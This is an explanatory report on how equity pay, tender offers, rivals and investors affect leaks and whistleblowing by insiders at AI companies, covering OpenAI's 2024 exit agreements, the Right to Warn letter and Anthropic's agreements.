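# Leaks and whistleblowing at AI companies: how equity pay, rivals and investors affect what insiders disclose

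## What insiders disclose and how AI companies pay them

Leaks and whistleblowing are two ways that insiders at AI companies disclose non-public information. Insiders are contractors and current or former employees of the firms that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A leak is any unauthorised disclosure of such information, whatever the motive or recipient. Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who might act on it, inside or outside the company. A disclosure can be both, as when an engineer sends a newspaper an internal safety report without permission. Taking the same report to a manager is whistleblowing but not a leak. Telling a friend at a rival company how the next model works is only a leak.

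AI companies pay their staff largely in equity (shares or other claims on the company's value). Employees lose part of it if they leave early, and at a private company they can sell the rest only when the company arranges a sale. An insider who loses their job over a disclosure can therefore lose far more than a salary. People disagree about how much this affects behaviour. Some critics say that equity buys silence. Others respond that AI companies have secrets worth guarding and that staff who own shares guard them better. It can also be argued that conscience, fear and law matter more than money.

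### What insiders know

*How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the safety research group Redwood Research, tries to estimate the information gap between people inside and outside AI companies. Buck, an outsider who talks to company staff all the time, imagined choosing between a job at a leading AI company, with access to all its private information, and a crystal ball showing what Buck would otherwise learn some months later. Buck judged the two equally useful for making AI go well if the crystal ball showed about two and a half months ahead. Company staff whom Buck asked gave similar answers. This is a guess by someone unusually well connected, and a regulator or reporter without those friendships would presumably put the figure higher.

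In their judgement, the most important private knowledge is about safety work itself: how companies train models to behave as intended, what goes wrong, and what staff do about it. For instance, outsiders know very little about how the leading companies do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Insiders also see how colleagues react to evidence that a model is misbehaving, and whether managers can be trusted under pressure. These things are hardly secrets in the legal sense, but they are hard to judge from outside.

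Knowledge of unreleased models matters somewhat less. OpenAI finished the main phase of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months, but competition has since pushed companies to release faster. Buck and Anders give the least weight to algorithms. Models that anyone can download are not far behind closed ones, which suggests that the companies with closed models have few technical secrets of great value to a safety researcher. A competitor would surely rank things differently, since a technique that makes training cheaper may be worth a lot of money even if it is irrelevant to safety.

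Few insiders see everything, because companies keep sensitive projects separate from one another. Buck and Anders think a technical employee's knowledge is probably more than halfway from an outside researcher's to the chief executive's. They expect outsiders to fall further behind if one company uses AI to speed up its research and gets so far ahead that it no longer needs to release its best models promptly.

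### Five kinds of disclosure

Reporting a danger to a regulator is the clearest case of whistleblowing. The insider gives evidence of a hazard or a breach of law to an official with the power to act, usually to prevent harm, though a grudge or the hope of a reward may also motivate them. It is also the kind of disclosure outside the company that is most likely to be lawful. US rules already forbid companies to impede staff who contact the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, was written for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders with concerns, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. It analyses a bill that would protect AI staff who report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or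 a supervisor with authority to investigate. Staff would need a reasonable belief in what they report, so a resentful employee with good evidence could still qualify.

An insider may also give the same documents to a journalist. This is whistleblowing if they concern wrongdoing or danger, because publicity can force a company or a government to act, but only a leak if they concern a launch date or a quarrel among executives. The insider has weaker legal protection in either case. Gitau and colleagues note that the bill does not cover going public, whereas some other countries protect public disclosure of an imminent and serious risk. An insider who has signed a confidentiality agreement and goes to the press may face dismissal and a lawsuit even when the story is true.

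Sharing research with an outside safety group is often neither a leak nor whistleblowing. Companies give outside evaluators access to models before release under written agreements, and their researchers discuss their work with people elsewhere. Buck and Anders report that researchers Buck knows through AI safety usually share only what their employer would approve of, while others occasionally volunteer what seem to be important commercial secrets. Such sharing is lawful if the company permits it. An insider who shares without permission has probably broken a contract, even if the motive was public-spirited, and the act counts as whistleblowing only if the material points to a danger that the group could do something about.

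An insider who takes trade secrets to a rival or a foreign state usually wants money or a better job, or acts out of loyalty to another country. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Giving it to a rival or a foreign state is not whistleblowing, because the recipient wants to use the information rather than to correct a wrong. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime in the United States, with heavier penalties when the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. An engineer who moves to a competitor may generally take skills and experience, but not files or code. A lot of talk between employees of different companies falls somewhere between the two. Buck reports getting "great gossip" about one AI company from friends at another.

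The last act is releasing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, and nobody can recall the weights once they are on the internet. A company may lawfully publish its own weights, and several do. An insider who publishes them without permission, perhaps believing that everyone should have the technology, gives away one of the company's most valuable trade secrets. This is hard to see as whistleblowing, because someone worried about what a model can do could send the test results to a regulator without releasing the model.

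### How equity becomes money

A company that pays in equity grants an employee a number of shares, or rights to shares, which become the employee's own in instalments under a vesting schedule. American technology companies commonly spread a grant over four years and let nothing vest before the first anniversary, though practice varies. Employees who leave normally forfeit their unvested equity and keep what has vested, but OpenAI's exit agreements, which became public in 2024, put vested equity at risk too.

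A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now, so it has value only if the share price ends up above that fixed price. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff held options with an average fixed price of $2.91 when the company listed its shares at $83 in November 2026. Each of those options had gained about $80. Employees must pay the fixed price to use their options, and many companies give departing employees only about 90 days to do so.

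A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise to deliver a share once the employee has met conditions such as working for a set number of years. The employee does not pay for the share, so an RSU keeps some value even after the share price falls. Private companies often add a second condition, such as a stock market listing, partly because the employee owes income tax when the share is delivered.

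For years OpenAI gave staff profit participation units, which were a claim on part of the company's future profits, instead of ordinary shares. Staff could sell these units to investors, so in practice their value depended on what investors would pay for a stake in OpenAI. Gitau and colleagues describe the company's pay as a mix of restricted stock units (RSUs) and profit units.

Even after their equity vests, employees of a private company can't easily sell it. The shares don't trade on a public exchange, securities law restricts their resale, and the company's own agreements usually let it block a sale to a private buyer. Employees therefore wait for a tender offer, in which the company, or investors it has approved, will buy a limited number of shares at a set price by a set date. The company decides whether to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell.

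Suppose an engineer receives 10,000 RSUs when the shares are worth $100 each, for a total grant of $1 million. A quarter of the units vest at the end of each year, with no other condition. During the second year the share price rises to $500, making the grant worth $5 million on paper. The engineer resigns on the second anniversary, keeps 5,000 units worth $2.5 million and forfeits the other 5,000, which are now worth two and a half times the original value of the whole grant.

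Soon afterwards the company holds a tender offer at $500 a share. If the engineer misses it, because the company has excluded former staff or the deadline passes, the $2.5 million in shares remains unsold. By the next sale the price might be $200.

| What the engineer does | Units kept | Price at sale | Cash before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves after eleven months | 0 | none | $0 |
| Leaves after two years, misses the tender offer, sells in the next | 5,000 | $200 | $1 million |
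| Leaves after two years, sells in the tender offer | 5,000 | $500 | $2.5 million |
| Stays four years, sells with the price still at $500 | 10,000 | $500 | $5 million |

If the engineer who left after two years had received 10,000 options at a fixed price of $100 instead of the RSUs, buying the 5,000 vested shares would have cost $500,000, and selling them at $500 each would have brought a profit of $2 million.

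A fivefold rise is modest by the industry's recent standards. Late in 2023 OpenAI was preparing a sale of staff shares that valued it at about $86 billion (Clark, Holmes and Victor, *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*). By November 2026 it had reportedly raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). That is more than fourteen times as much, though each share gained less because the company had issued new ones.

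### How much staff earn

Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which median pay for Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. That is roughly $245,000 to $317,000 in equity a year, or $1 million to $1.3 million over four years, so the hypothetical grant above is an ordinary size.

Anthropic's own accounts give a higher figure. According to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026), the company's updated prospectus reported $1.7 billion in employee compensation expenses for the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month (nearly $1.3 million a year). The two figures are not directly comparable, because a few very large awards can raise the average across all staff without changing the median engineer's pay, and the accounting cost of an equity award may differ from what an employee reports on a salary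 website. Kabir also mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and who left after one year.

Annual pay understates what longer-serving staff have at stake, because their old grants have multiplied in value. The shares behind Anthropic's outstanding options and RSUs were worth $232.5 billion at the listing price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). That averages about $44 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees, before tax and the roughly $5 billion that option holders must pay for their shares. Outstanding awards also normally include some that have not vested.

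The $44 million figure is also not typical. Cameron relays an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and that 600 early ones held more than $100 million. If that is about right, the median employee held roughly $10 million, which is still many years' salary.

### When staff can sell

OpenAI has let its staff sell shares in a series of tender offers. Fortune (2024) reported that in the December 2024 offer, where the buyer was the Japanese investor SoftBank, each participant could sell up to $10 million of vested stock and had until 24 December to decide. Current employees were guaranteed the full amount, but former employees would have to sell less if too many people wanted to take part. People who had resigned therefore kept their shares but had a poorer chance of selling them.

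The October 2025 sale was much bigger. More than 600 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to outside investors, and about 75 of them reached a new limit of $30 million each, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026), which draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Those 75 people would account for about a third of the money. OpenAI also requires staff to hold their equity for two years before selling, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Reaped $6.6 Billion in Pre-IPO Stock Sale*, so many who had joined after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 could sell for the first time. One OpenAI employee may therefore have sold $30 million of shares while a colleague has yet to sell any.

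CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, at a valuation of $852 billion. Staff who sold then missed a rise of nearly half in the company's valuation by November. Waiting to sell is also risky, because a planned sale can fall through or the price can drop. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. The dismissal put a share sale in its final stages in doubt, and three former employees who had planned to take part told Clark and colleagues that they no longer expected it to happen, or expected a lower price.

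Augment reports that Anthropic completed a tender offer in April 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion. Seven months later it listed on the Nasdaq exchange at more than three times that valuation. Its staff no longer depend on tender offers to sell shares, but a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a time after a listing, covers most of their stock. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and that another 35% becomes eligible for sale after the company publishes its results for 2026.

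Directors, officers, consultants and current and former employees could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the rest of the timetable, which covers investors' shares as well as those of staff. More shares can be sold on 15 December, 5 and 19 January and 2 February, then about 1.7 billion after the annual results, and the remainder in stages over the following year. The price can change while holders wait to sell. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and at $88.30 on the second.

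xAI now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* mentions, and SpaceX listed its own shares in June 2026. More than 900 million of them came out of lock-up on 6 August, according to Towfighi (2026), in *More than 900 million SpaceX shares unlock today. Here's what to know*. Any xAI employee who holds SpaceX stock can sell it on the open market once it has vested and the lock-up on it has ended.

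## The view that equity buys silence

Some insiders and campaigners argue that AI companies use equity to buy silence. A company that decides whether staff keep their shares, and when they may sell them, can ask for promises in return. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call equity in this industry "both the paycheck and the leash". Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). The argument applies even to staff with ordinary financial motives, because an employee who angers the company may lose years of past earnings as well as a job.

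Insiders' silence matters more if outsiders have no other way to learn what goes wrong. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Most of the evidence that equity keeps insiders quiet comes from one company, OpenAI, in 2024.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years, mainly on forecasting, and announced his resignation in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work). In May he confirmed on the forum LessWrong that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. He was replying to simeon_c, a user who wanted donors to reward the refusal. Kokotajlo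 thought the equity he had given up was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* values the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, based on press estimates.

He told the forum that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't sure yet what he would say or whether the sacrifice was worth it. Refusing to sign left him free to give his opinion of the company, but the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining still barred him from publishing its secrets.

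Under the exit papers that OpenAI (2024) used that year, anyone with vested units had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep them. The release was a promise not to sue over past events, including retaliation and violations of whistleblower laws. It also required employees to keep its terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, and to make no disparaging statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", with no end date. If OpenAI established a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal costs. The only payment in the contract was equity that had already vested, so employees received nothing new for signing.

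The release did allow one important kind of whistleblowing, which was giving information to government agencies. But it restricted what former employees could say to journalists, other researchers and the public, even when they relied on published facts. According to Whistleblower Network News, Kelsey Piper, the journalist who broke the story, thought that telling a friend that OpenAI's latest paper was poor might count as a breach. That may overstate the clause's reach, given its wording about harming the company's reputation. But a former employee with $2 million at stake had little reason to risk such a remark.

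OpenAI's power over vested units came from the operating agreement of Aestas (2023), a company that handled staff equity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed it in April 2023. Under the agreement, departing members lost all their units if they did not sign a general release of claims within 60 days. The release requirement did not mention non-disparagement, but it let the company decide what form of release was acceptable, and OpenAI included a non-disparagement promise in the form.

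The company had other powers over people who had left:

- It could buy back their units at any time, at what the agreement called fair market value.
- It could decide who took part in a tender offer, how many units they sold and at what price.
- It could cancel the units of anyone it had removed as a member on certain grounds. One ground was a good-faith finding that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to the company's interests, which might well describe a prominent critic.

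Vox, where Piper worked, obtained hundreds of pages of documents and described how the company used these powers. Most people signed the exit papers, which in two cases expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to find a lawyer, and a company representative replied that the agreement had to be signed within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and learned by email that not signing "could impact your equity".

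One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers, in which it dropped the threat to cancel his units but warned that he would be ineligible for future tender offers. He would still own the equity but might never be able to sell it. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer whom Piper consulted, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Technology companies often ask departing staff to sign non-disparagement terms, but usually offer extra money in return.

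### The company's retreat

Vox published its first article on 17 May 2024. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. On 22 May Vox published documents signed by Altman and other executives. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement, though he may not have read the relevant clauses. Jason Kwon, one of the other executives, had told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

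OpenAI then told former employees in a memo, which CNBC saw, that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. The company removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing ones, except where the promise was mutual. Kokotajlo therefore kept the units he thought he had given up.

OpenAI could have silenced people just by threatening to cancel their equity, as Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* points out. If everyone gives in, the company never has to carry out the threat. Vox reported threats rather than actual cancellations, so OpenAI's statement that it never took anyone's vested equity may well be true. AIWI relays an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. The post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counted only seven people who had publicly reported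 that the terms did not bind them.

Nobody knows how many of the people who signed would otherwise have criticised OpenAI. Most people who leave a job never attack their employer in public, and some of those 500 presumably admired the company. The secrecy clause makes the number even harder to estimate, because former employees who stayed silent could not say why.

The first round of promises did not cover tender offers, but OpenAI changed those rules too in June 2024, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). In at least two earlier offers, former employees could sell at most $2 million of equity while current employees could sell $10 million, and former employees who had joined competitors could not take part. OpenAI had told Vox that former employees had historically been eligible to sell "at the same price" wherever they worked, without mentioning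 how much they could sell. Under the new rules, it gave everyone the same limit, let people who worked for competitors take part and promised not to force anyone to sell units back. Current employees kept priority whenever sellers outnumbered buyers.

The old ban on competitors could have affected senior people at rival companies. Fortune noted that the December 2024 offer might allow Anthropic leaders Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark to sell any OpenAI shares they still owned.

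OpenAI made these changes voluntarily. Bullock and Arnold (2025) stress in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the law that let it propose such terms did not change, so another AI company could propose similar ones. They add that an agreement can deter people even if a court would refuse to enforce it, because few employees want to be sued to find out.

### The open letter and the SEC complaint

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know a lot about the risks of their systems, have financial reasons to avoid oversight and have only weak duties to inform governments. They wrote that until governments supervise the companies effectively, insiders are among the few people who can hold them to account. Ordinary whistleblower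 laws don't help much, because they mostly protect reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks come from conduct that is still legal.

The signatories asked companies to accept four principles. First, companies should stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and should not punish critics "by hindering any vested economic benefit". Second, they should set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Third, they should support open criticism as long as it protects trade secrets. Fourth, they should not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, insiders should try it first.

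Only the first of these demands mentions equity. The letter's main complaint is about confidentiality agreements, which would restrict staff even if a company paid them entirely in cash. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found little detail in the public allegations. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the *New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. If so, removing the threat to equity allowed former staff to voice general distrust but not to publish the evidence for it.

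The list of names fits the view a little better. All five OpenAI signatories who gave their names had already left, and the four who still worked there stayed anonymous. The only current employee to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose parent company is publicly traded. But the OpenAI staff may equally have feared for their jobs, and one Google employee is too few for a good comparison.

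In July 2024 news broke that OpenAI whistleblowers had also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their letter to its chair, dated 1 July, was sent on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. Rule 21F-17 bans companies, including private ones, from impeding such reports, and the SEC can punish a company for imposing a restrictive agreement even if the agreement stopped nobody from reporting. Sayidali and colleagues mention a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, including one with an $18 million penalty.

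Five senators wrote to Altman that month. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) followed on 1 August with questions about whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, how many employees had asked for permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023. AIWI found no public sign that the SEC had acted on the complaint. The SEC may have closed the matter because OpenAI had already dropped the worst terms, or because the exit papers expressly allowed reports to agencies, but this is speculation.

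### Anthropic's agreements

After the OpenAI story, people asked about Anthropic, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish replied in July 2024. Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that it had never tied them to vested equity, so nobody had risked their shares by criticising the company. Anthropic had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. Anyone who had signed them could say so, and the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

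A severance agreement normally offers extra money for signing. Someone who turned down Anthropic's terms would have lost that money, whereas people leaving OpenAI stood to lose, as far as they knew, all the equity they had earned. McCandlish acknowledged, however, that some of Anthropic's agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, now scores companies on whether their agreements could block reports about safety. According to AIWI, the January 2026 edition gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that its agreements could not. OpenAI and Google received 7. Meta and xAI received 0 because they had not published any such protection, so their scores do not show what their contracts contain.

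### Three ways in which equity can deter disclosure

A damaging disclosure may lower the share price and so reduce the value of the insider's own shares. This can happen even if the company doesn't retaliate or know who was responsible, so anonymity offers no protection against the loss. If the price falls by 5%, an insider with $2 million in shares loses $100,000. Colleagues and investors lose far more in total, and colleagues may not forgive whoever caused the loss.

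Only the person who made the disclosure risks forfeiting equity, and only if the company identifies them and acts. OpenAI's promises in 2024 concerned vested equity, so an employee who is dismissed can still lose unvested equity. The hypothetical engineer in the previous section would lose $2.5 million of unvested units if dismissed after two years. Part of that is pay for work the engineer would no longer do. A similar job elsewhere with a new grant of $1 million over four years would replace $500,000 of it over the next two years, leaving a net loss of about $2 million. Ordinary contract terms can produce a loss this large if the share price has risen a lot.

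An insider excluded from a tender offer owns shares that they can't turn into cash. OpenAI (2025) treats any transfer without its written consent as void, including pledging the shares as security for a loan, so an excluded holder cannot easily borrow against them either. They may also have to wait a long time for the next offer. According to CNBC (2024), the company had held three tender offers by June 2024: in mid-2021, in spring 2023, and from November 2023 to March 2024. Anyone who missed the 2021 offer waited almost two years for another.

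An employee shut out of OpenAI's early 2024 share sale might have profited from the wait if the company later let them sell, because its valuation has risen about fourteenfold since late 2023. But an employee deciding whether to speak in 2024 could not have known that, and might have needed the money for a house or a lawyer. Public companies can't block sales in this way because their staff can sell on the stock market once any lock-up has ended.

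### The insider's sum

A simple formula brings these costs together. Let *E* be the value of the equity an insider holds, *q* the chance of losing it because of the disclosure, *d* the fraction by which the disclosure lowers the share price, and *L* the loss to the insider's career, such as lost salary and worse job prospects. Then

expected cost = *qE* + (1 − *q*)*dE* + *L*

The factor (1 − *q*) is there because a fall in price only matters if the insider still has the shares. Disclosure is worthwhile to the insider only if its moral value to them plus any financial award exceeds this cost. Moral value here means the most money the insider would give up to get the information out.

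For someone with $2 million in equity, about what Kokotajlo had at stake, the forfeiture term *qE* is $200,000 if the chance of losing it is 10% and $1 million if the chance is 50%. The table also includes a 5% price fall, chosen only for illustration.

| Chance of losing the equity | Forfeiture term | Loss from lower price | Total before career loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
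| 10% | $200,000 | $90,000 | $290,000 |
| 50% | $1 million | $50,000 | $1.05 million |

At these values, the chance of forfeiture matters much more than the price. The career loss may matter just as much. Anthropic's engineers report median pay of $557,000 a year. An engineer who would otherwise earn that much and spends a year out of work loses more than any amount in the 10% row.

The insider's decision depends on their own estimate of *q*, which can be far from the true figure. OpenAI may never have cancelled any vested units. But a departing employee in early 2024 had a written threat, a seven-day deadline and no former colleagues who were free to explain what happened to people who refused. That employee could reasonably have estimated *q* at 50%. The memo in May should have lowered the estimate to nearly zero for vested units.

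Later events can raise the estimate again. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody can prove it was retaliation, but think staff will take it as a warning anyway. Employees who suspect retaliation will think they are more likely to lose their own jobs and unvested shares, even if their suspicion is wrong.

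The formula has no separate term for exclusion from tender offers. Permanent exclusion is close to forfeiture, while a short delay is more like a modest fall in the share price. Unvested shares also need a separate estimate, since a company can take them simply by dismissing the employee.

The exit papers also affected whistleblower awards. The SEC can pay a whistleblower 10 to 30% of a penalty above $1 million, and OpenAI's release waived the employee's right to money if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. An employee reading the contract without a lawyer might have assumed that this covered SEC awards, though a lawyer might have argued that it did not.

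Kokotajlo thought he had lost the equity by refusing to sign, so for him *q* was near 100%. He had already resigned, which presumably reduced any further harm to his career. The right to criticise OpenAI later was apparently worth about $2 million to him, even before he knew how he would use it. A colleague who had the same worries but valued that right less would have signed. On the view that equity buys silence, such colleagues are the main concern. There is no record of how many there were.

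### When wealth frees people to speak

Equity can also make it easier for insiders to speak out. Once they have sold their shares, the company can no longer take them away, and the money can pay for lawyers and years without a salary. In October 2025, some OpenAI staff each sold $30 million of shares, so they could afford to lose their jobs more easily than most civil servants or factory inspectors could.

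The insider's sum leaves this out because it counts every dollar equally. One insider might have 85% of their wealth in unsold equity, while a colleague has $30 million in the bank and $2 million in unsold shares. If both lose their shares, the colleague loses only about 6% of their wealth. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's welfare. On that assumption, the first insider's loss of welfare is about thirty times the colleague's, even if both lose $2 million.

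Whether equity keeps people silent depends a good deal on timing. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported in August 2025 on early talks about the sale that took place that October. Anyone at OpenAI thinking of speaking out that summer had a strong reason to wait two months. Silence should therefore be most common shortly before a sale, especially among people who have never sold shares and have large amounts still to vest. Long-serving staff who have already taken part in several sales should find it easier to speak.

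New grants weaken the freeing effect of money, since an employee who has sold $30 million of shares may still hold another $30 million. People who could retire but choose to stay also probably think well of the company, or at least enjoy the work. Money therefore probably frees former employees more than current ones. In April 2025, nine former OpenAI employees joined more than 20 other people in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in the company's restructuring (Goldman, 2025). By then OpenAI had withdrawn its non-disparagement terms, and former staff had been able to sell up to $10 million of shares each. Either change could have made signing easier.

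Anthropic may soon provide a better test. It says it never threatened vested equity, so there is no such threat to remove, and its staff will be able to sell more of their shares as the lock-up ends over the next year or so. If unsold equity keeps people quiet, criticism from Anthropic's current and former employees should become more common during 2027. If little changes, either they have little to complain about or something else is holding them back.

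## The view that secrets need guarding from rivals and ownership helps

Employers would say that staff often keep quiet because much of what they know ought to stay secret. A company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on experiments to find a better way of training models, and a competitor that learns the method can copy it for very little. If OpenAI is worth $1.25 trillion, a leak that cut its value by 0.1% would cost its owners $1.25 billion. Investors would be less willing to fund such research if any employee could give away the results.

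Foreign governments want the same information. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) notes that AI has become a strategic asset for the United States since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. American companies are under pressure to protect it. A state that obtained model weights could run the model without paying to train it.

Safety work needs some privacy too. People who investigate a model's misbehaviour have to write down embarrassing facts and half-formed guesses. If they expect their messages to appear in the press, they will write less, and managers will let fewer people take part. OpenAI made a similar argument after dismissing three safety staff in October 2026, saying that its work depended on "a high degree of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

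Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three people OpenAI fired, partly agree. In September the news site The Information reported concerns that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, would be harder to monitor. The three deny being the source in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They also say the article undermined their own attempt to get several companies to agree on limits for models that nobody can monitor. A leak about a safety problem can therefore damage efforts to fix it.

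### What ownership adds

Paying staff in shares is meant to make them care about the company's secrets. If a leak lowered the share price by 1%, an employee with $2 million in shares would lose $20,000, while Anthropic's staff together would lose about $2.3 billion at the listing price. Staff as a group therefore have a strong reason to watch for leaks, but each employee has a much weaker one, because a rival could easily offer more than $20,000 for a useful secret. Ownership is probably better at preventing careless talk than theft.

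Ownership may also encourage one kind of whistleblowing. Shareholders lose money when a fraud comes to light, and they usually lose more if it has had years to grow. Suppose the share price would fall by a fraction *d*₁ if an employee exposed a fraud now and by *d*₂ if it came out later. Let *p* be the chance that it comes out later if the employee says nothing, and *h* the chance that the employee still holds the shares at that point. Ignoring retaliation, the employee is better off exposing it now if

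*d*₁ < *h* × *p* × *d*₂

This condition doesn't depend on the size of the holding. A larger holding makes the employee care more about the outcome, whether the incentive is to disclose or to stay silent.

Suppose an employee who knows of a fraud holds $2 million in shares. Disclosing it now would cut the share price by 5%, while staying silent would leave a 60% chance that it is exposed later and the price falls by 50%. Speaking up would cost the employee $100,000. Staying silent would cost an expected $600,000 if the employee is sure to hold the shares throughout, but only $60,000 if there is a 90% chance of selling them first. Restrictions on selling, which critics call a leash, therefore give staff a reason to stop a fraud early. Selling on undisclosed bad news can be illegal, but an employee who sells in every tender offer would be hard to catch.

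The threat of retaliation can easily reverse the result. If the employee who must hold the shares thinks there is more than about a 26% chance of losing all of them for speaking up, staying silent again becomes the better financial choice. The employers' argument therefore depends on employers not retaliating, or at least on staff believing that they won't. Experiments have tested whether shareholders report more.

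A more basic problem is that the argument covers only harms that shareholders eventually pay for. Invented revenue figures are one such harm, since investors will want their money back. But a model that helps strangers build weapons might do enormous damage without anyone tracing it to the company, and an employee who thought only about the share price would have no reason to report the risk.

### Staff warnings about OpenAI's security

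Some OpenAI employees tried to protect the company's secrets through internal channels. In AsiaOne's account, five people said that staff had raised security concerns, including with top leaders and the board, since before ChatGPT launched. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information fairly easily. Most of the company's code was in a single repository, so anyone with access could read details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it.

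Some of these employees concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and keeps much of its most sensitive work, including model weights, in separate places with strict access controls. In August 2026 an OpenAI executive reportedly moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

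If the secrets are worth billions, and staff with shares kept asking for better protection, the company should have acted sooner. It may have judged that a few months' lead over competitors was worth more than tighter controls. That would be a reasonable commercial decision, but it makes it harder for employers to insist that every unauthorised conversation with a safety researcher is a grave threat. It is also unclear whether share ownership prompted the warnings, because staff who worried about foreign spies would presumably have raised the issue without owning shares.

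### Poaching and replacement pay

An employee who leaves normally forfeits unvested equity, but a competitor can replace it. In June 2025 Sam Altman said on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in annual pay, and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Altman had an interest in portraying Meta as desperate and his own staff as loyal. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a few senior people had received offers of that size, and that the offers were not simple signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, one of several researchers who moved from OpenAI to Meta that summer, denied getting a $100 million signing bonus.

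The exact sums matter less than a competitor's ability to pay them. The hypothetical engineer described earlier resigns after two years and forfeits stock units worth $2.5 million. The table compares what happens to the engineer's equity over the next two years.

| What the engineer does | Equity forfeited | New equity over two years | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins a rival that replaces the forfeited units | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $0 |
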